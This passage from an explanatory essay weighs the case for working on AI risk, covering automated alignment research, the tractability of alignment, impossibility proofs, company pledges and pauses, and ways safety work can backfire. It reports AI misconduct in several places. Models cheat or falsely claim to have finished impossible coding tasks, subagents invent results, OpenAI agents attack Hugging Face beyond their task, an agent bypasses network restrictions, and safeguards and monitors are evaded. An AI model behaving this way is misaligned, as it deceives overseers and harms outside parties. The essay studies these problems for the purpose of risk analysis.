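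The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had to find a way to detect when the data given to a model no longer resembles its training data. It tried six ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such method could exist. Its reviewer called this a "huge leap". Both agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, but it never recommended accepting any of them. The agents added caveats instead of starting again and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

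Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software. The model found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and acknowledges that some of its core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and companies have released better ones since. The result shows what AI agents could do in mid-2026 and may not hold for long.

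Carlsmith's essay helps explain why the same model did so well in one study and so badly in the other. He distinguishes kinds of research by how people judge them. In "number-go-up" research, such as the work on Anthropic's ten faults, a score shows whether a method helped. In normal science, researchers must also judge whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it, and the agents failed at this in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, offers few experiments or proofs, so people must rely on argument. Alignment needs all three kinds, and neither study tested conceptual research.

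### Why safety may lag behind

A company can tell fairly easily whether a model has become more capable, but it is harder to tell whether it has become safer, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues think AI may therefore speed up safety research less than capabilities research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that companies will eventually be able to tell from their revenue whether capabilities research worked, while people can only use their own fallible judgement to decide whether a system is aligned.

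Safety experiments may also take longer. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for 48 hours, a 48-hour run leaves time for only one test.

These are reasons to expect a gap, but nobody has measured it well. Chan and colleagues report that it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams more or less than that of other teams. Carlsmith points out that companies have the same difficulty in other fields. A firm that wants AI to invent business strategies or cancer treatments must learn to judge work that can't be scored quickly, so it has a reason to pay for better methods of judging. But those methods may arrive only after AI has automated most capabilities research. Mistakes may also do more harm in safety research, because a company can repeat a failed training run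 but may get no second chance after releasing a dangerous system that it believed was safe.

### Who checks the work?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could mislead people even if no AI system were trying to deceive them. Before releasing a new model, a company has to combine many research results into an estimate of how dangerous the model is, and it can't safely check that estimate by releasing the model. If developers train AI systems to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

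Shared errors make the estimate even harder. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their training.

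Some AI systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, the monitors flagged only 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers, so the figure leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 couldn't recognise in its own copies. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their experiments, though subordinate agents misreported or invented results five times. The main agent caught the error each time.

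Carlsmith is more hopeful, because the AI systems he has in mind need only match top human experts, whose work people can already evaluate to some extent. He would start with experimental research and use it to improve methods for checking everything else. For example, researchers could train a model on easy problems and test whether it stays reliable on harder ones that they can still check. That would give them some idea of how it will behave on problems they can't check. The method fails if the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own, because it could behave well on just the problems people can check.

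Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods for checking research done by AI have serious gaps, and Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of making them good enough. Neither view is a reason to wait, since people will need those methods before they can rely on the research.

Competition could also leave less time to use each generation of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that if a race doubles the speed of development, companies have half as long to use each generation before the next replaces it. A company that would have used a model for twelve months of safety research would get only six. Running more copies of the model can make up for some of the loss, but it can't shorten an experiment that takes months.

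Companies in a race also have a reason to use most of their AI labour to make models more capable. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the team responsible a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. The 7,500 researcher-years in the example above would go to safety only if companies chose to use them that way.

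### What can wait and what cannot

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that advanced AI creates. But some of those problems will arrive before it does, and others can only be solved before it arrives. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but a country that is already far ahead has much less reason to agree.

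Many institutions also change too slowly for researchers to wait until AI can do this work better. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a law that takes two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could help people deliberate but can't speed up legislation and cultural change at will.

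Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good research to train an AI on and few experts to judge its work. Someone also has to build the tools and training tasks that an AI would need to do the research. The table applies these arguments to particular tasks.

| Task | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training out a fault that already has good tests | Largely | AI agents can already do this cheaply |
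| Writing code and running routine experiments | Largely | Agents need little help with the engineering |
| Aligning systems far more capable than people | Much of it | Expert-level AI could do most of the work, if people can trust it |
| Designing tests for faults that nobody can yet measure | No | Without a test, agents have nothing to improve |
| Learning to check AI research and detect scheming | No | People need this before they hand over the work |
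| Agreeing how countries will share power or resources in space | No | The leader may later have no reason to agree |
| Spreading data centres and chip production among democracies | No | Concentrated power is hard to undo |

The argument for leaving research to AI applies most strongly to someone who plans to spend five years refining defences against a well-measured fault, and much less to someone who designs tests or negotiates agreements. But which tasks can be left to AI will change. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would automatically turn a few examples of a new fault into a test, which would make some of the work on tests less urgent too. Work on international agreements is less likely to become less urgent, because much of the delay comes from needing people's consent.

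The argument is also a weaker reason to switch causes than it seems, because if AI soon outperforms alignment researchers, it may soon outperform economists and vaccine designers too. Moving to another field of research avoids the problem only if the results will help people before AI overtakes the researchers there, or if the work depends on experiments that AI can't speed up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse give drug development as an example of work that depends on such experiments. The argument doesn't affect the case for buying malaria nets, because nets can save children who would otherwise die before AI's discoveries could help them.

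## Is the problem one that more effort can solve?

Some tasks, such as designing tests and negotiating agreements, can't wait for better AI, but people could do them on time and still change nothing. Some people who accept the danger decline to work on it because they think extra work matters only if alignment is hard enough to need it but still solvable in time. They expect AI companies and the people already in the field to manage an easy problem without help, and they think any help is wasted if the problem is impossible or too hard to finish in time.

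Someone who thinks the problem has a 45% chance of being easy, a 35% chance of being hopeless and a 20% chance of being somewhere in between would cut the value of their own work to a fifth. That is a serious discount, but two or three of the halvings in the earlier formula would have a similar effect. The work would be pointless only if the chance of the in-between case were close to zero, and it takes a lot of confidence to claim that when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

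The argument also undervalues work in the cases where the problem is easy or hopeless. Even an easy problem stays unsolved until somebody does the work. One person can safely leave it to others, but if a thousand researchers all did so, they would remove the effort they were counting on. If the problem is hopeless, good evidence of that would be very useful if it persuaded governments to stop anyone building the most dangerous systems. A policy that delayed those systems by five years would also give researchers enough time for more effort to make the difference in some cases that would otherwise be hopeless.

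### Returns when nobody knows the difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt devised a simple way to estimate what extra work achieves on a problem like this. He assumes that the problem has a threshold, D. Any amount of work short of D achieves nothing, and reaching D solves the problem completely, much as 99 steps of a 100-step proof don't prove a theorem. When nobody can guess D even to the nearest power of ten, he treats every power of ten within a plausible range as equally likely. If x is the least effort that might be enough and y is the most that might be needed, then

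chance that z units of effort are enough = log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

Suppose alignment might take anything from 100 to 100 million researcher-years, with each of the six orders of magnitude in that range equally likely, and the world will do 10,000 researcher-years of work before dangerous systems arrive. The chance of success is then 33.3%. Doing 10% more work raises it to 34.0%, a gain of about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is the same from any starting point inside the range, because equal percentage increases cover equal distances on a logarithmic scale.

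The squeeze lowers this figure. If the chance that the difficulty lies in the range is only one in five, the gain is about 0.14 points. Doubling the effort would then add about one point, the same tractability as in the earlier example where each newcomer averted 8,000 expected deaths.

| Assumptions | Gain from 10% more effort, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Difficulty certainly within a range of six orders of magnitude | 0.69 |
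| The same, but three orders of magnitude | 1.38 |
| The same, but twelve orders of magnitude | 0.34 |
| Six orders of magnitude, one-in-five chance of being in the range | 0.14 |
| Six orders of magnitude, one-in-a-hundred chance of being in the range | 0.007 |
| Total effort still below the bottom of the range | 0 |

The width of the range makes little difference to the estimated gain. If one person's hardest plausible case is a million times harder than another's, their estimates will differ only by a factor of about two. The chance that the problem is solvable at all matters much more, because the gain is proportional to it. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt concludes that guesses about difficulty rarely change the estimate by more than a factor of ten, unless the problem is probably impossible or success is still far out of reach.

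*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reaches a similar conclusion. It assumes that doubling the effort on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem would be ten times less tractable if getting that 10% chance took a thousand times the effort, and few solvable problems are that hard. The essay excludes problems that may be unsolvable in theory and those that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. In the comments, one reader estimated that people had already spent 100,000 hours on alignment without any consensus on a solution. Another cited MIRI's view that there was no promising way to attack the core of the problem.

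Because the model assumes that a solution exists, past failure raises the expected gain from further effort. If researchers have worked through the first three of the six orders of magnitude without success, the difficulty must lie in the other three, so the gain from 10% more effort doubles to 1.38 percentage points. But if there was an 80% chance at the outset that the problem was impossible, the same failure raises that chance to 89%, and the gain barely increases, from 0.14 to 0.15 points.

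The even spread across powers of ten also just expresses ignorance, and people who know something about a problem should use what they know. One commenter gave the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced and distributed a vaccine for billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a real difference. If alignment needs a few very expensive experiments on frontier models, small grants may achieve less than the formula suggests.

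For most research problems, extra work affects when someone finds a solution more than whether anyone ever does. Cotton-Barratt used this idea to estimate that a dollar spent on nuclear fusion research would return about $22, mostly because people would get the benefits sooner. Work on AI risk has to succeed before dangerous systems arrive, so only the work done by then counts.

### What the impossibility results prove

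Some writers claim to show that no amount of effort can solve alignment. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) criticizes safety researchers for assuming they can control a highly capable machine when nobody has shown that this is possible. Computer scientists usually check that a problem isn't in an unsolvable class before they invest in solving it. He concludes that the control problem has no solution and that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate when everyone's survival is at stake.

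His conclusion draws on results about what computers can't decide. A perfect checker would be a program that could inspect any other program and always determine correctly whether it would ever do harm. It would have to work on a program that runs a harmless calculation and then does something harmful if the calculation ends. To judge that program, the checker would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the perfect checker can't exist either.

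*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, a general version of this result, to advanced AI and argues that no verifier can certify safe behaviour across all possible inputs. The theorem covers safety because safety depends on what a program does. It does not cover simple facts about a program's description, such as its length. The paper adds that some systems may be safe even though nobody can prove it within a given mathematical framework.

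However, a developer needs to show that only one program is safe, not judge every possible program, and she can design that program to make the proof easier. Engineers have long been able to prove that key pieces of software work correctly, at great expense, and in *AI in 2025*, Gleave (2025) expects AI to make this much cheaper. Nobody currently knows how to do the same for everything a large language model might say or do, but Turing's result doesn't rule it out.

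Yampolskiy chose the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and he left cases of average difficulty for later work. He thinks technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. Even so, they may first have to deal with less capable systems that could help them prepare. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated assumptions or that "I can't see any way to do that". Much pessimism about alignment is of the second kind, and a single good idea could refute it.

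Partial safety is valuable even when complete safety is impossible. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of one within a century would be 63%. Cutting the annual risk to 0.1% would lower that to about 10%. Neither level of risk is safe by Yampolskiy's standard, but most people would much prefer the lower one.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a paper he first released in February 2025, asks a different question: how much communication does alignment need? Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines N agents, some human and some AI, who start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if their estimates for every objective end up within a small distance ε of one another, with high probability. He proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number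 of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1 ÷ ε)

This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of bits needed, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. That isn't prohibitive for a short list of objectives, but it is if people want a separate objective for every situation an AI might meet. Just 50 yes-or-no facts can describe about a million billion different situations.

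Agents with limited computing power face a further difficulty because they learn about the world by sampling it. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million samples, testers will usually need about a million samples to see it once. Nayebi shows that in some cases the work needed grows exponentially with the number of possible situations. He concludes that no training process can cover every case, so some reward hacking will always remain. In one example, the upper limit on the steps two agents need, even with very loose standards of agreement, is greater than the number of atoms in the universe. That limit applies to one particular procedure, and a better one might need fewer steps.

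Nayebi himself calls alignment "tractable in principle" if people limit the number of objectives and concentrate on the situations where failure would be worst. In related work, he proposes a small set of objectives intended to keep an AI open to correction and shutdown, which MIRI had posed as a problem a decade earlier. His results help more with choosing projects than with deciding whether to work on AI risk. They count against trying to teach a machine all human values and in favour of testing a few critical behaviours thoroughly.

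Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that such proofs concern the worst case and that people may be able to solve narrow alignment problems. He objects more broadly to the idea of a finished solution. People disagree about what they want from AI, their wishes change, and using AI may change those wishes. Systems that behave well individually can also behave badly together. Großmann quotes one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack went beyond the intended task but carried on, partly because its peers were doing it.

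If Großmann is right, alignment has no threshold D, and safety is more like public health, where work is never complete but each improvement helps. That would make the squeeze argument much weaker, because it assumes the problem is either solved or not. But someone who joins the field hoping to help solve the problem completely would be disappointed.

### Pledges, pauses and laws

Political work could matter even if technical work fails, since it might give researchers more time or prevent anyone from building systems they can't control. But the effect of extra effort is harder to predict than in technical work. A large enough team might eventually prove a theorem, whereas a government can refuse to sign a treaty however many policy researchers work on it.

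In 2024 many people in the field hoped company safety policies would help with some of this. Under the original proposal, a company would stop scaling up its models if tests found dangerous abilities it wasn't ready to handle. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by someone who helped draft that proposal, argues that it probably won't work. Most other companies adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, and many don't mention withdrawing a model.

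Anthropic then loosened its own policy in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause hurts a company most when a rival is close behind, so the new policy removed the promise for the cases when it would have been hardest to keep.

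The White House accord of 29 September has a similar weakness, since no court can enforce it. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

Yet companies have paused some of their work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. After an agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to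 the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also abandoned a release planned for October.

These pauses are evidence that companies will accept some cost and delay after a visible failure. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. Each company decided for itself what to pause, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. It is also hard to say how much credit AI risk work deserves for the pauses, because a company whose agents have just attacked a stranger has legal and commercial reasons to stop anyway.

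Laws depend less on a company's goodwill. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, takes effect in January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. But politicians can weaken laws too. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

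Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks many people wrongly see AI companies as trapped in a race they all wish they could leave. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that some companies don't believe in the risks and others may be willing to take them. He thought progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies. He therefore sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

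A year later, some leaders sounded more willing to slow down. Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and Sam Altman agreed. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If one large company refuses to slow down, all the others can lose ground by doing so voluntarily, so Karnofsky's case for mandatory rules doesn't depend on most companies being reckless.

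Public opinion may help. *Have we already lost?* lists Americans' suspicion of AI and large technology companies among its reasons for hope, and notes that the public broadly supported SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. But many voters worry about electricity use and jobs, and have given little thought to extinction. A commenter warned that rules written to satisfy those concerns might do nothing about existential risk, or even make good policy harder to pass. The commenter also feared that the issue would become partisan, with at least one American party firmly in favour of AI.

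### Plenty to do, but no assurance of success

Karnofsky has given the most optimistic recent account of the available work. He used to find AI safety frustrating because people mostly theorised or tried to persuade others to care. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he lists 39 projects with clear goals that need people to work on them. They include training deceptive models to study how to detect them, building filters against misuse, and preventing anyone from planting secret loyalties in a model. He says researchers can now usually tell whether they have solved the problem they set themselves.

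This is a good answer to the claim that nobody has a plan of attack, but it doesn't show how much the projects would reduce the risk. Because the projects have clear measures of success, automated researchers may also soon do them cheaply. Karnofsky, who thinks an AI company will be the best place for many people to work, has a financial stake in the subject because his wife co-founded Anthropic.

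Filters against misuse show how a project can make progress without solving the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards that make attacks harder. But Gleave reports that his AI safety non-profit, FAR.AI, needed only a week or two of testing to find methods that always bypassed the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. Although he still sees tractable research on deception, he agrees with the *International AI Safety Report* that no existing method reliably prevents unsafe outputs.

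Karnofsky rates the world's handling of AI close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. Yet he puts the odds of a good outcome at roughly even, because he can imagine "success without dignity", in which people muddle through. Early human-level systems might be imperfectly aligned but still useful and fairly easy to contain, and even a few months with them could yield millions of person-years of safety research. Someone who shares his odds has little reason to accept the squeeze, which requires confidence that the problem is either easy or hopeless.

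*Have we already lost?* concludes that we haven't, but it gives reasons for despair besides broken company pledges. AI is progressing so quickly that the author can't rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. Ambitious attempts to solve large parts of alignment, including efforts to understand whole networks, have not had major success. The American government openly opposes "AI safety" and has alienated allies whose cooperation an international agreement would need.

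The series' most important reason for hope is that improvised safety methods have kept working on more capable models than some people expected. When its author wrote in early 2026, models were still poor at acting covertly, their written reasoning still helped people monitor them, and there was no sign that they were pursuing consistent goals. Most of the government safety institutes and company safety teams that existed in 2024 had also survived.

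The attack on Hugging Face that July makes the first of these reasons less comforting, since OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack does not refute the claim about consistent goals, because the agents seemed concerned mainly with the test they had been given. One commenter had already questioned whether the absence of scheming was good news, because if models began to scheme while they were still fairly weak, companies could publish the evidence and make a much stronger case for slowing down.

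Readers also disagreed about where extra people could still help. The series argues that most of the field's talent has gone to Anthropic, leaving little of an independent community. Some commenters called this an exaggeration, and one thought it clearly false for policy work, forecasting and public opinion. The claim is more plausible for technical research, because many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models. Companies also publish some of their findings late or never, so an outside researcher may spend months on a problem that a company has already solved.

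## Can work on AI risk make things worse?

Holden Karnofsky is optimistic about the available projects but accepts that his total impact may be negative. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked him whether today's well-defined safety projects were about 60% likely to help, or closer to 51%. Karnofsky tended to think the odds were worse than 51 to 49. A researcher who works out how to detect scheming models might lead companies to adopt her method when a different one would have worked. She might also make them think the problem is solved, or help a small group use obedient AI to seize power. Karnofsky has also heard many stories of people who did great safety work but badly annoyed someone.

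Wiblin was more hopeful about the next few decades. He thought that work on interpretability, alignment and security would probably make no difference, but that any difference it did make was about 60% likely to be for the better. Karnofsky partly agreed, since some of his doubt concerns effects over billions of years, which nobody can foresee. The gap between the two answers is large, because if the possible help and harm are equally big, a project with odds of 60 to 40 has a fifth of the value it would have if it could only help, while one with odds of 51 to 49 has a fiftieth.

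In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) lists the dangers he takes seriously. He thinks safety work could speed up AI, lead to bad regulation, polarise politics and create a false sense of security. He also lists the risks that people in control of AI might rule worse than AI would, that AI systems might suffer under control or come to resent it, and that the field might lose its integrity as it grows and becomes more professional. He tentatively put the chance that the field had done more good than harm so far at about 60%.

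### Did people worried about AI speed it up?

Schmied says that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He gives no evidence, but the public record supports the claim.

Shane Legg was already worried that advanced AI could wipe out humanity when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a conference run by the institute that later became MIRI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both described AI as a grave threat in the year or so before they helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Staff who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million.

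It is much harder to say how long advanced AI would have taken without them. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But OpenAI did more than anyone to show the effects of making such models very large, and Google hurried out its own chatbot after ChatGPT appeared. Some acceleration is therefore likely, at least in product releases, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

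In a 2026 discussion of programmes that recruit and train people for the field, one participant thought that such efforts had probably done much more harm than good if the three companies counted as their results. Others replied that anyone who counts the companies as a harm must also count the benefits of a community that had studied the danger for years. One of them doubted that a world with slower AI progress would have used the extra time well, because it would have faced the same risks with less understanding. That may be right, but it is a guess about what would have happened.

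A model of competition between AI companies suggests that founding another one can do harm even if its staff care about safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the cases he calibrated, more companies meant more total risk, even where each put a smaller share of its computing power into research. One company's restraint also achieved much less than a rule binding all of them, because its rivals only partly slowed down.

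Karnofsky draws a different conclusion from the fact that one company's restraint has little effect. He would like AI to progress more slowly, other things being equal, but he thinks that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He therefore thinks people who care about safety lose more than they gain by leaving. This is a better argument for staying at an existing company than for having founded it, since the other companies were fewer and weaker when it was founded.

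Safety research can also speed up AI directly. The usual example is learning from human preferences, a method that Paul Christiano helped to invent and that was used to train ChatGPT. In a January 2023 essay, Christiano judged that research on the method had done more good than harm. He argued that researchers have to get simple methods working before they can study how those methods fail. He also thought the method had added little to the commercial value of language models, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, companies would have adopted the method eventually, and holding it back would have hidden what models could already do and made later progress more abrupt.

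Christiano knew the research firsthand, but he was also judging his own work. ChatGPT's popularity, which brought a great deal of money into AI, counts against his claim about commercial value but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows whether a chatbot trained only by imitation would have been as popular.

The 2026 discussion also tried to work out how many safety researchers a training programme must produce for each graduate who goes on to advance capabilities. One participant imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that adds 500 people to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This ratio is a reasonable measure if adding capabilities researchers shortens the time before dangerous systems arrive in proportion to their numbers. In the example, that time would shrink by about 5% while the number of safety researchers grew by half, so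 people would do about 43% more safety work before dangerous systems arrived.

Real programmes seem to do much better than that. An analysis of former participants in MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, found 49% working on alignment or control, 29% doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% working on capabilities. Later data was less favourable, with about eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. Even that ratio is far better than the break-even point suggested by a participant who spoke for the programme, who put it at one new safety researcher for every 100 new capabilities researchers and thought one for every ten was also reasonable.

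But both figures are for typical researchers, and one graduate who founds a successful AI company could outweigh hundreds of them. Another participant objected that some of the people counted as safety researchers only keep current systems controllable, which lets companies build stronger ones. A third suggested asking whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI. That test would cast doubt on the jobs at AI companies that Karnofsky recommends.

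The danger of speeding up AI development is greatest for people who found or fund AI companies, and for researchers whose methods make products more useful. It hardly applies to someone drafting liability law. Schmied notes that some people now worry that interpretability research and tests of dangerous abilities also speed up development. A researcher can reduce the danger by choosing problems where success doesn't depend on greater capability, as the Safetywashing study recommended.

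### Safer systems and earlier releases

Research that makes a system safer can also make a company more willing to release it. Suppose a company will launch a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 15%. Its latest system has a 30% risk, so the company doesn't launch it. If safety researchers then cut that risk to 10%, the company launches the system, and the actual chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10%.

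The result reverses if the company would have launched anyway, because the same research then lowers the risk from 30% to 10%. If p is the probability that somebody would have launched the unsafe system, the risk without the research is 0.3 × p, so the research reduces the risk whenever p is more than one in three. Karnofsky, who thinks many developers dismiss the risks, would presumably put p well above that.

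Economists have studied this effect in road safety. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies of seat-belt laws mostly found that they reduced deaths, with little sign of more dangerous driving. Riskier behaviour often offsets some of a gain in safety, but seldom all of it.

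Nobody has measured the effect for AI, but it almost certainly exists. Company safety policies allow the release of a model with dangerous abilities once the safeguards are ready, so better safeguards bring some releases forward. The effect does the most damage when a company overestimates its safeguards. In the example, if the research had actually cut the risk only to 20%, the company would have launched a system that exceeded the company's own risk limit.

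This objection applies to technical research that isn't matched by stricter limits. If a law lowered the company's limit from 15% to 5%, the company couldn't release the system with a 10% risk until researchers reduced the risk further. Policy work like this makes technical research more valuable, because companies can't offset all of each safety improvement by launching sooner.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

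Laws can backfire too, even when every company obeys them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a market with two kinds of firm. One creates a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. The creator decides how safe to make the model, and the adapting firm can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

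A simple version shows what goes wrong. Let the revenue equal the product's final safety score, split equally, and let each firm's cost be the square of the improvement it makes. Each firm's profit is then

profit = ½ × final safety − (own improvement)²

With no regulation, each firm improves safety by 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product ends up with a score of 0.5.

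Now suppose a regulator requires the adapting firm, but not the creator, to deliver a score of at least 0.49. The creator can stop spending on safety because the law obliges the other firm to reach that score by itself. The adapting firm still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market and meets only the required minimum.

| Rule | Creator's contribution | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
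|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| At least 0.49 from the adapting firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| At least 0.5 from the creator and 1 from the adapting firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss is small here, but a weaker standard can do more damage. At 0.38, the creator would still choose to contribute nothing, and safety would fall by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the rule has no effect, because the creator earns more by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form, some weak standard reduces safety, as long as both firms get some of the revenue. In a more complicated example, a standard imposed only on the three adapting firms made two of their three products less safe.

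Stronger standards that apply to both firms reverse the result. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this outcome by agreement alone, because once the creator had brought the model to 0.5, the adapting firm would have earned more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1. The law makes the adapting firm's promise to go on to 1 credible, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A standard above 0.5 on the adapting firm alone would also keep regulation from backfiring, though it would leave that firm with almost no profit.

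The model is not based on data from real companies. It also fits ordinary product safety better than catastrophe prevention, because it assumes that customers pay for safety. Customers may pay for accurate medical advice, but they have little reason to pay extra for an AI that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen. If safety brought in no revenue, neither firm would provide any, so a weak standard could not reduce it.

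So the result is a reason to be wary of one kind of law, in which the regulator sets a low standard and applies it only to downstream firms. Most people who work on AI risk want rules for the developers of the largest models. The EU's AI Act places some of its duties on those developers, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Those rules have other dangers. Wiblin observed that limiting AI to a few closely supervised projects makes a loss of control less likely but a power grab by a small group easier.

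### False reassurance, polarisation and lost credibility

Work that makes AI look safer than it is can weaken the pressure to make it safe. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Schmied's list, considered this the most significant danger. He accused companies such as Anthropic of recruiting naive young effective altruists for safety work that is little more than corporate virtue-signalling.

There is good evidence that safety scores can mislead, since many mostly measure general capability. There is less evidence that misleading scores have kept a government or company from acting. Safety researchers themselves have exposed many of the misleading scores, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not make OpenAI look safe. The objection is much stronger against work that produces a certificate or a good score than against work that tries to find failures.

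Political campaigns can also backfire. If one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other may oppose it, and a reasonable rule could become impossible to pass. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a push to pause AI could lead the main companies to close ranks, play down the risk and shut out the experts who worry about it. Such a push could also radicalise some supporters, and another commenter on Schmied's list feared that a few people would turn to violence.

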